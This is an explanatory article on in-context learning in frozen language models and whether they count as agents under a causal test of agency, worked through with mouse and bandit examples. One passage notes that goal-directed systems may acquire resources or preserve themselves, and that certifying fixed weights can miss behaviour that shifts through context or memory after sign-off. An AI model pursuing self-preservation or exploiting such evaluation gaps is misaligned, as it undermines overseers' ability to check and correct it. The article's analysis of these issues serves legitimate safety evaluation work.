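# In-context adaptation and agency in frozen language models

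## Frozen language models and how their behaviour still changes

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Repeatedly choosing a piece, adding it to the end and running the program again produces a reply, code or a command for another program. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A company trains a model and then serves the same finished copy to many people. Their conversations do not change that copy, but its behaviour still varies with what they type, and during a long task a model may drop a method after receiving an error message. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this variation, and in particular whether it can make an unchanging model an agent, meaning a system that acts as it does because of what its actions bring about.

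### Weights, training and use

The program is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and θ stands for the full set of weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

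Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for desirable outputs.

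A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Text goes in as numbers, each layer transforms those numbers using its weights, and probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) come out. Changing the weights usually also requires a backward pass, which works back from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that selecting an action needs only a forward pass, while the backward pass can require a lot of memory and computation for a large network.

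Once a trained language model is deployed, or put to use, it normally runs only forward passes. Each pass produces temporary numbers inside the network that depend on the text, but the next conversation starts from the same weights θ. A model is frozen when its weights do not change during use. Developers may still replace it. Bengio and colleagues list continual fine-tuning, meaning further rounds of training on top of earlier ones, among the ways companies keep a released product up to date. Each round produces a new set of weights, and the new model is then frozen too.

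A new fact can therefore reach a model through its weights or through its prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two methods. In the first, 20 facts arrive one at a time, and training on each fact turns the current weights θ_{i−1} into new weights θ_i. The researchers then question the model without showing it the fact, so any effect of the training has to come from the weights. In the second, the weights stay at their original values θ_0, and the fact goes into the prompt with the question. Most of what follows concerns the second method.

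### Context

The context is the text that a model's output depends on at a given moment. A person chatting with an assistant sees mainly their own messages and the replies, but the context usually also includes standing instructions from the developer, documents returned by a search, the model's earlier actions, and error messages and other feedback. The maximum length of the context was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, for GPT-3, and is far larger for current models.

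Software outside the network has to assemble this text. Engineers call this software scaffolding, and it gives the model tools, keeps records and decides what to show the model next. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) separates the decision model, which turns observations and context into actions, from the context manager, which selects the evidence that the decision model gets. The context manager can be a crude rule, such as keeping the last fifty messages, or a separate learned system.

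The separation matters because a context is temporary. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026), a paper from a firm that works on AI memory, describes how an assistant that works out a difficult request today usually starts from zero when the same request recurs tomorrow. The paper's remedy is an external store. After each episode, the system summarises what happened as short rules in ordinary language, and it adds the relevant ones to the context when a similar request arrives. Experience then lasts beyond a single session because the stored notes have changed, although θ has not.

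### Policies and induced policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s), or π_θ(a | s) when a network with weights θ computes it.

For a language model, somebody has to decide what counts as one action. It could be a single token, but larger units are often more useful. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, treat a complete program as one action in their coding tasks, and a short command such as moving to the kitchen as one action in a simulated science lesson. The probability of a longer action follows from the token probabilities by multiplication. If action a consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, w_n, then

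π_θ(a | s, C) = p_θ(w₁ | s, C) × p_θ(w₂ | s, C, w₁) × … × p_θ(w_n | s, C, w₁, …, w_{n−1}),

where C is the context apart from the description of the present situation. Holding C constant leaves a rule that depends on the situation alone. This is the induced policy: the policy that a frozen model follows given one particular context.

Suppose a model sends parcels using either of two couriers, North and South. The situation s is always the same short message, that a parcel is ready and the model must pick a courier. In context A, a log lists the last three parcels sent with North as arrived and the last three sent with South as missing. Context B swaps the two names. A model might then give π_θ(North | s, A) = 0.9 and π_θ(North | s, B) = 0.2 (invented figures). The weights and the situation are the same in both cases, but the model mostly picks North in context A and South in context B.

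This can be described accurately in two ways. The first is that a single, unchanging rule takes both s and C as inputs. The second is that each context has its own rule for responding to s, and the model moves from one rule to another as the log changes. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A railway timetable has different entries for weekdays and Sundays, but nobody would say that it adapts to Sunday. A clerk who stops using a courier after three lost parcels does adapt, even though the clerk's dispositions could in principle also be written down as a very long table. Much of the dispute about frozen models is over which description is relevant, and for what purpose.

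*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptation in statistical terms, as a mapping from a context c to adapted parameters θ(c), and counts prompting a language model as an implicit case. On this view, a frozen network with a changing context behaves somewhat as if its parameters had changed. The paper proves an exact equivalence between explicit and implicit adaptation only under restrictive conditions, including fixed features and a linear final step, so for a full-size language model this view is better taken as a helpful way of thinking than as a theorem.

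### In-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3. Before then, researchers usually collected thousands of labelled examples for each new task and trained the model further on them. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the task into the input, with no backward pass at any stage. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only an instruction, such as to translate English into French. In the one-shot setting it also received one worked example, and in the few-shot setting it received as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The input ended with an English word for the model to translate.

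"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes two loops. In the outer loop, training slowly changes the weights and gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning", takes place within the forward pass as the model processes a single sequence.

The term "in-context learning" may overstate what the model does. A model that sees five English–French pairs and then translates a sixth word might have learned something new from the pairs, or it might have learned French during training and used the pairs only to identify the task. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms were meant to remain neutral between these two explanations. It is still safest to use "in-context learning" neutrally, to mean improvement or change in a frozen model's outputs that comes from material in its context, whatever the mechanism.

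### In-context reinforcement learning

Worked examples show a model what to do. Often nobody has any to offer, and the only information available is how well an attempt went. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this case. At each step t the system is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, a number that scores the result; its action also affects which state comes next. The aim is a policy with a high expected return,

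J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises J by changing θ. As Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, observe, the standard practice is to train a policy on one problem and then deploy it, fixed, on that same problem. If the goals or the workings of the environment change, the policy often fails, and someone has to train it again.

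In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning in which the material is the model's own past actions and the rewards they earned. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the notation in its simplest form. The context begins empty, C_0 = ∅, and by step t it has become

C_t = ((s₀, a₀, r₀), …, (s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})).

The model draws its next action from π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t), the environment returns a reward, and the software appends the new entry to the list. The parameters θ stay fixed as the list grows. In the parcel case, the log is empty on the first day. The model picks a courier, perhaps more or less at random, and the software records the choice with a 1 if the parcel arrives and a 0 if it does not. The second choice then depends on one record, and the third on two. Kwon and colleagues use a coarser version in which each entry is a whole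 attempt at a task, τ_i, together with its reward r_i, written out as text in a chosen format. The designer's choice of format determines what information is kept from each attempt.

Moeini and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Laskin and colleagues with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning", though they trace the idea back to 2016. Definitions since then have differed. Moeini and colleagues use the term for a process inside the network, in which the forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm on the context. They present this as a hypothesis about why performance improves. Run and Ding prefer to define it by behaviour. They would show the model the same observation in different contexts and check whether its actions shift in the direction that the evidence in each context supports. The new actions must also do better at the task. They exclude one-off prompting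 because it involves no repeated cycle of action and feedback. Kwon and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether rewards contribute at all when a model improves over repeated attempts. The definition by material doesn't depend on how these questions are answered, so a system can be an instance of in-context reinforcement learning before anyone knows what its rewards contribute.

### Two meanings of "agent"

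In current engineering, an agent is a kind of product. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines it as a computational entity that uses a language model as a central component for choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal, implemented by joining the model to control logic, stored state and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more emphasis on independence, defining an agent as a system that plans, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. "Language-model agent" is a reasonable name for such systems, and one can usually tell whether it applies from how a system is built.

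Philosophers and some AI theorists use the word "agent" for a property that a system may or may not have, whatever its builder calls it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed one influential test, the causal criterion, under which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

The two meanings are easily confused, partly because the engineering definitions borrow vocabulary from the other meaning. The Singapore document describes agents as performing tasks "adaptively", and almost every definition mentions goals, without specifying what would have to change, and in response to what, for those words to be true. Several authors have criticised this usage. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues for redefining the term. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model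 Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) concludes that these systems are not agents in the normal sense, and warns that people will tend to treat them as if they were. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports the critics' view that language models have no goal-directedness independent of their prompts. That objection bears directly on induced policies, because it treats dependence on the context as a reason to deny agency. Someone who thinks of the context as the channel through which a frozen model adapts would see the same dependence as a reason to attribute agency.

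### The question, and why inspectors need an answer

Kenton and colleagues thought that a system that never updates its weights could not, in general, have agency if agency requires adapting to what one's actions do. They reasoned that a learnt policy is frozen after training and so will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

The argument is clearly right for a policy that responds only to the present situation. If the couriers' reliability changes and no news of it enters the model's input, the model's choices cannot change either. When the context includes a log, the argument needs another step, because the induced policy can change while the weights stay fixed. Whether that change is adaptation in the required sense depends on what counts as the policy, and on whether one is testing the bare weights, the weights with one context, or the whole product with its memory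 and scaffolding. It also depends on how actual models behave, since a policy can change with its context for reasons that have little to do with the consequences of its actions.

This matters in practice to people who inspect deployed systems, such as evaluators at AI companies and outside auditors. Kenton and colleagues wanted a way to identify agents because a system that competently pursues a goal can become dangerous in situations its designers did not foresee, and because many goals give a system reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. An inspector who relies on the engineering label will look for these tendencies in every product sold as an agent and may miss them elsewhere. An inspector who concludes that a frozen model cannot be an agent may examine only the training process and never check what the model would do if its actions began to have different effects during use.

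Certification adds to the difficulty. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which explores how a released model might keep learning in its own weights, points out that the benchmark report, the red-team review (an organised attempt to make the model misbehave) and the external sign-off all refer to one specific set of stored numbers. Changing those numbers puts the certification in doubt. A frozen model avoids this problem because anyone with access to the file can confirm that it is the one the inspectors tested. But the file fixes only the weights θ, and behaviour in use follows π_θ(a | s, C), which also depends on the context C. A memory store like the one the Memory Company describes keeps filling after sign-off, so two copies of a certified model can come to follow different induced policies. Bengio and colleagues already warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not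 reliably predict risk in real use. If frozen models do adapt to the effects of their actions, inspectors will have to vary those effects during the test and give the model enough feedback to respond.

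## The causal test of agency: adapting when actions have different effects

Testing for agency by changing what a system's actions do requires deciding what kind of change to make and which responses count. Kenton and colleagues answer both questions formally. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems whose outputs are moved by reasons: an agent acts as it does because it expects a result that it wants. For example, a firm sets its price to maximise profit. If it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something different. The causal criterion makes this a general requirement: an agent must be a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

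The requirement concerns what a system *would* do if its actions had different effects, so a record of its normal behaviour can't show whether the system meets it. Someone has to change those effects and observe how the system responds, or at least reason through how it would respond.

### Object-level variables and mechanism variables

The formal version uses structural causal models, a standard way of representing causes. An equation sets each variable's value based on random noise and the variables that directly cause it. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect, or child. An intervention replaces one or more equations, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the rest unchanged.

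Kenton and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which contain two kinds of variable. An object-level variable stands for something that happens in one episode, such as an action or an outcome. A mechanism variable stands for how an object-level variable depends on its causes. Every object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, Ṽ, with an arrow from Ṽ to V. The mechanism of an outcome might be a probability. The mechanism of an action is the decision rule, which is the whole policy if the system has only one decision to make.

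The running example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and either gets some cheese (U = 1) or doesn't (U = 0). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left with probability 1 − q. The object-level graph is therefore D → X → U. The mechanism X̃ is the slip parameter p, Ũ is the cheese parameter q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

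Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents violate this assumption. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that an agent chooses its decision rule based on the game's parameters and everyone else's decision rules, so arrows run from those mechanisms into its own. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from X̃ and Ũ into D̃, which means they go from the mechanisms of later events to the mechanism of an earlier one. The mouse settled on its rule after learning how slippery the floor tends to be and where the cheese tends to lie, so these arrows don't imply backward causation.

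The kind of intervention matters because a system can adapt to a change only if it has a chance to learn about it. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to how some part of the world works, made so that the system can adapt. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse enters the same grid repeatedly and adapts only on the basis of earlier visits. A mechanism intervention then applies on every visit, and the experimenters discover the new decision rule by watching many visits after the mouse has finished learning (strictly, they would need infinitely many). An object-level intervention changes a variable on one visit only, so the mouse cannot adapt to it. The distinction comes from game theory, where *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made afterwards.

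### The mouse with numbers

Kenton and colleagues set p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. So

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

P(cheese | left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

Going right is clearly better. Suppose the experimenters then start putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1. This swaps the two probabilities. A mouse that keeps going right finds cheese on only 30% of its visits, while an informed mouse switches to the left and gets back to 70%.

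Changing the ice has a similar effect. If q stays at 0.9 but p drops to 0.25, the mouse slips more often than not, and it does best by heading left and sliding into the right-hand square. If both parameters change, right is best again. Subtracting one probability from the other gives a formula that covers every case:

P(cheese | right) − P(cheese | left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Choosing right is better when p and q are both above or both below one half, and choosing left is better when one is above and the other is below. The best decision rule therefore depends on both mechanisms, which is why two arrows point into D̃.

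All of this applies to an *informed* mouse. If the experimenters moved the cheese without warning on a single visit, the mouse would go right and probably miss it, but that wouldn't show that the mouse was not an agent.

### Terminal edges and the cut-off test

An arrow into a decision rule doesn't show why the mouse responds to the changed variable. The mouse might care about the variable only because it leads to something else, or it might be responding for a reason unconnected with the effects of its own action. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenters need to be able to break the link between a variable and its consequences in a way the mouse can learn about.

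The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention. It sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. In symbols, where Pa(V) stands for the parents of V and "do" marks an intervention,

Pr(V | Pa(V), do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

To remove all the effects of a variable, the experimenters make each of its children stop depending on it. In the mouse example, they can do this by setting p or q to 0.5. At p = 0.5, the floor is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses, so D no longer affects X. At q = 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse's position doesn't affect its chance of eating.

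Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to changes in W̃ after structural mechanism interventions have removed the effects of W on its children.
2. Ṽ does not respond to changes in W̃ once structural mechanism interventions have removed the effects of V on its children.

Condition 1 tests whether the outcome, W, matters for its own sake, which it does if the decision rule still tracks W when W leads to nothing further. Condition 2, the cut-off test, is about the action, V. A system that was responding because of what its action does should stop responding when its action does nothing. The formal definition of a terminal edge needs both conditions, but *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes terminal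 edges using only condition 1.

The edge from the cheese parameter to the mouse's rule meets condition 1 because getting the cheese has no children in the graph, so there is nothing to remove. For the cut-off test, the experimenters set p = 0.5 and then move the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1. The formula gives a difference of zero both times. The mouse finds cheese on half its visits whichever way it turns, so if it had been switching sides to get cheese, it now has no reason to. The experimenters could instead carry the mouse to the right-hand square on every visit. Moving the cheese would then cut its chance of finding cheese from 0.9 to 0.1, whatever it chose. The response disappears in either case, so this edge is terminal.

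The arrow from the slip parameter to the mouse's rule fails condition 1. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. With q = 0.5, its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 gives it no reason to change its rule.

A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would fail the cut-off test. When the cheese moves, the mouse turns the other way, which looks like adaptation, but it still turns with the smell on the ice at p = 0.5, where turning is useless. A language model could behave similarly in the parcel example. It might name whichever courier is praised in the log because favourable words make that name a likelier continuation, and it might keep doing so after being told that a clerk now picks the courier and ignores its answer. Its output would change in both situations, but only the cut-off test would reveal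 that the change had nothing to do with getting parcels delivered.

### From experiments to decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into two algorithms. The first builds the mechanised causal graph from experiments. For each pair of variables W and V, it holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies W, and draws an arrow from W to V if the distribution of V changes. It does this for both mechanism and object-level variables, then checks whether each arrow between mechanisms meets the two conditions for a terminal edge.

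The second algorithm needs no further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, the algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility, something an agent values for its own sake. Any variable with neither label is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The only terminal edge in the mouse's graph runs from Ũ to D̃, so the direction the mouse chooses is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

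Holding everything else fixed has surprising results in systems with several parts. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses an action A using a critic's predictions of the reward for each possible action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the actual reward, R. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as Y, the predicted reward for its chosen action, and the critic's as −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate. If actions start to lead to different states, the critic's rule changes because its old predictions would be wrong. If the critic's rule is held fixed, the actor's doesn't change. The algorithms therefore find two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility, although the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

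Kenton and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that a coarser graph with a single agent would also describe the system accurately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They define when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, including under interventions, and show that the actor and critic together count as one agent that chooses the best response for obtaining reward. So a system can meet the criterion as a whole even if no single part adapts to the outcome the whole pursues.

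### When the test finds a decision

The algorithms will identify a decision under four conditions, which Kenton and colleagues list:

- The model includes the relevant utility, or some variable on the causal path from the decision to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape the agent's behaviour.
- The experimenters have mechanism interventions that change which policy is best.
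- They carry these out in such a way that the agent's policy can respond.

Experimenters can easily fail to meet the third condition by accident. If they reduce q from 0.9 to 0.8, the mouse still finds cheese with probability 0.65 by going right and 0.35 by going left, so it has no reason to switch, however well it understands the change. Moving the cheese unannounced on a single visit would violate the last condition. A system that doesn't respond may therefore not be an agent, or the change may have been too small or hidden from the system.

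These conditions protect only against missing a decision, and the algorithms could still find one where none exists. The paper proves that this cannot happen under five stronger assumptions, which ensure that the two algorithms recover exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents. The most demanding assumption is that every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation, under any combination of mechanism interventions. This also implies that the agents can learn of each intervention, since otherwise they could not respond to it optimally. Another assumption is that an agent that finds several rules equally good always picks the same one. Otherwise, a mouse would fail the cut-off test merely because it changed direction arbitrarily at p = 0.5.

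The experimenters must also be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. The proof shows why, using a decision D that leads to a utility U. The experimenters first make each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 1. An optimal agent chooses D = 1. They then reverse the last link, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 0, and the agent switches to D = 0. Finally, they cut D off from its children. All decision rules then yield the same utility, so the agent keeps its preferred rule and no longer responds to changes in the last link. The edge from Ũ to D̃ is therefore terminal, and the algorithm labels D a decision.

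The other half of the proof, which shows that only decisions get the label, is less impressive because it assumes that only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a natural process showed the same pattern, the algorithms would mislabel it as a decision, and the theorem would not rule this out.

The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from the groups of other agents. Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate it. When a human and a robot share a single utility, the algorithms merge them into one agent. When one agent's decision affects another agent's utility but has no causal path to its own utility, the algorithms misclassify the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is still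 correct in both examples, and that the error arises when the second algorithm interprets it.

Real animals, people and AI systems don't act optimally under every possible intervention, so an inspector can learn little from the theorem about how often the test will give wrong answers in practice. The abstract of the 2022 paper referred simply to discovering agents from empirical data. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, worded this more carefully by adding "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

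### The rock in the pipe, and a rival definition

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its size is then optimal for stopping the water, and someone who saw only the result might suppose that it was there for that purpose. Kenton and colleagues use the causal criterion to separate the two possibilities. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size as before. No arrow runs from the mechanism of the water flow to the mechanism of the rock's size, so the algorithms find no decision. (A plumber who had chosen the rock to fit would have chosen a bigger one, so the plumber and rock together would pass.)

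Jørgensen and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a slightly different definition. They define an agent as anything that responds rationally to some utility in every setting of the other mechanisms. By this definition alone, everything is an agent. Even a rock responds perfectly rationally if its utility is the same whatever happens. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which a rock's never does. They also show that, under certain conditions on how the simple model summarises the detailed one, grouping parts whose mechanisms are all constant can never produce a non-trivial agent.

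The causal criterion competes with an older proposal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett, but they ask which kind of description best accounts for what a system has actually done. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system pursues it, with occasional mistakes. If M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the whole family of agent descriptions and the whole family of device descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, and an observer starts out undecided, then by Bayes' rule

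P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons, the test classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of roughly 940 to 1. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, but one that just turned whenever it met a wall did not.

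Kenton and colleagues describe this as a definition by compression, since a description that makes the behaviour more probable also allows a shorter record of it. They object, first, that there is nothing to compress when a system has very few possible behaviours, because "it goes right" is already as short as "it wants the cheese". Second, they object that the method looks only at what a system actually does, so it may count an accidentally optimal system as an agent. The rock is not the best example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short device description, and Orseau and colleagues themselves treat a falling stone as a device. The objection is stronger for a complicated system that happens to suit a purpose.

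The two approaches disagree most sharply about trained networks. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can choose strong moves directly from the position without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its moves well. They conclude that there can be strong reason to describe a purely reactive system as an agent. The causal criterion instead considers how the network would play if the rules changed so that the player with less territory wins. The board would look the same, so the network would presumably keep making the same moves and lose.

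Two of the researchers who proposed the causal criterion have since moved some way towards the rival approach. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how well the hypothesis that it pursues a goal predicts its behaviour. They object that the causal criterion gives a yes-or-no verdict where a degree would be more fitting, and that its algorithms are theoretical. Their most serious criticism is that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. They diagram essentially the same mouse example in two ways, once with the cheese's location as a mechanism and once with it as an ordinary variable, and the 2022 algorithms find an agent only in the first diagram. But they concede that their own score depends on the situations a system happens to meet, and that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate a system's true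 goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour so far.

### The verdicts, including the one on frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues informally apply their criterion to several familiar systems. Humans meet it because they usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions will have different consequences.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the temperature drops too low, and the room gets colder. The falling temperature readings are evidence of the change, but the thermostat's rule for using them stays the same. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

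Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. They count the training process as an agent because it adapts to what actions do, producing different policies in different environments. The resulting policy "in general, won't be an agent", because it is frozen, and most such systems would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them.

A frozen policy may still be harmful or goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created a system, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. A policy trained to reach some outcome may keep reaching it very competently as long as the world works as it did in training.

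Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human about a change in what their actions do, for example in natural language. One sentence about where the cheese will be from now on can replace hundreds of visits to the icy floor, and a person who changes direction after hearing it still counts as adapting. A thermostat or a typical game-playing policy can't take in such a sentence, but a language model can, through its context. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later work by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares three authors with the earlier paper, suggests that language models belong at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, where systems learn from others. It bases this partly on the fact that they "can be taught some things in the prompt".

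## Whether the test applies to a model with fixed weights

The verdict that Kenton and colleagues reached on frozen policies is hardest to defend for a language model whose context records what it did and what happened next. The argument that such a model can pass their test has four premises:

1. When the model's actions start to have different effects, the change leaves traces in the context.
2. These traces change the induced policy, π_θ(a | s, C).
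3. The induced policy, or something calculated from it, counts as the decision rule that has to adapt.
4. The policy changes because of what the actions bring about, and would stop changing if they brought about nothing.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how particular systems behave. *Zeva* (2026), which describes a robot control system, shows how both could be true. The robot's policy is frozen, but its context holds a series of records of what the robot saw, how it moved and what changed afterward. For example, if a drawer sticks, the usual pull moves it less than before, and the record of that pull is in the context when the robot tries again.

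Either premise can fail. A context manager may delete the messages that recorded the change, or the record may remain but have little effect. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models can form internal representations of something defined in the context but have trouble using them. The worked example below assumes a model that responds to rewards in its context, but how well real models do this is an empirical question.

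Premise 3 is more contentious. Engineers often talk as if it were true, but a convenient way of speaking doesn't establish what the causal criterion requires. For example, *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) treats context and weights as the two parts of a policy that can adapt. A language model turns records of people's work into notes, such as a preference for bold figure titles, and the paper calls the same network with the new notes an "adapted policy". An appendix to "Discovering Agents" is more helpful, although it concerns a much simpler system.

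### A bandit algorithm also has a fixed program

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know. Kenton and colleagues consider two rounds. In round 1 the algorithm chooses an arm, D₁, and receives a reward, U₁. In round 2 it chooses D₂ and receives U₂. The mechanisms D̃₁ and D̃₂ are the algorithm's policies in the two rounds, and Ũ₁ and Ũ₂ determine each arm's rewards. Arrows run from D₁ and U₁ into D̃₂ because the policy in round 2 depends on which arm the algorithm chose in round 1 and what reward it received.

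Two steps turn this diagram into a mechanised causal graph. The first is to marginalise D₁ and U₁, which means averaging over their possible values and removing them from the diagram while keeping their effects. Before this step, the payoffs in round 1 influence the later policy through the reward, Ũ₁ → U₁ → D̃₂. Afterwards, a direct arrow, Ũ₁ → D̃₂, replaces that path.

The second step merges the rounds. D̃₁ and D̃₂ become a single policy D̃, and Ũ₁ and Ũ₂ become a single payoff mechanism Ũ. Observing D̃ means observing the policy in round 2, after the algorithm has had a chance to learn. Intervening on Ũ means changing the payoffs in both rounds. The merged graph has one choice and one reward, D → U, with an arrow from Ũ to D̃. That arrow is terminal (the algorithm adapts to the reward for its own sake), so the procedure labels the choice of arm a decision and the reward a utility.

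Marginalising is necessary for the bandit to count as an agent in the formal sense. A mechanised causal graph may not contain an arrow from an object-level variable, which stands for an event in one episode, to a mechanism, and the discovery algorithm returns an error if it finds one. The arrows from D₁ and U₁ into D̃₂ break this rule, and marginalising removes them by folding the bandit's history into its policy.

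The program of a bandit algorithm doesn't change between rounds. A simple one keeps a running average of each arm's rewards and usually picks the arm with the higher average. The averages change, but the instructions for computing and using them are as fixed as the weights θ. If a fixed program were enough to rule out agency, the bandit algorithm would fail the test too, but Kenton and colleagues present it as a case where their method gives the expected answer.

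The location of the memory doesn't seem to matter for the causal test, which is whether the policy responds to changed payoffs. The bandit algorithm updates its own stored averages, whereas a frozen model only reads a log that other software keeps. But the algorithm would get the same test result if it kept its averages in a separate file.

### A frozen transformer in place of the algorithm

Suppose a frozen transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, replaces the bandit algorithm and has the log of earlier rounds in its context. To use invented figures, the model picks each arm with probability 0.5 when the log is empty, repeats its choice with probability 0.9 after a win, and switches with probability 0.9 after a loss. The left arm pays out with probability 0.8 and the right arm with 0.2. The experimenters run many two-round sessions, then swap the arms' payoff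 probabilities and run many more.

| Log after round 1 | Probability that the model picks left in round 2 | Frequency of this log before the swap | Frequency after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, won | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Left, lost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Right, won | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Right, lost | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The frequencies come from multiplying the probability of each first choice by the probability of the result. For example, "left, won" has a frequency of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before the swap. Weighting each response by the frequency of its log gives the overall probability of picking left in round 2:

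before the swap: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.74,

after the swap: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.26.

In general, if q stands for the payoffs,

P(a | q) = Σ_C P(C | q) × π_θ(a | C).

The payoffs affect only the first factor, the probability of each context, because the second factor is the frozen network. The change in the model's choices makes a practical difference, since the model wins round 2 with probability 0.644 both before and after the swap. If it had kept picking left 74% of the time, it would have won after the swap with probability 0.356.

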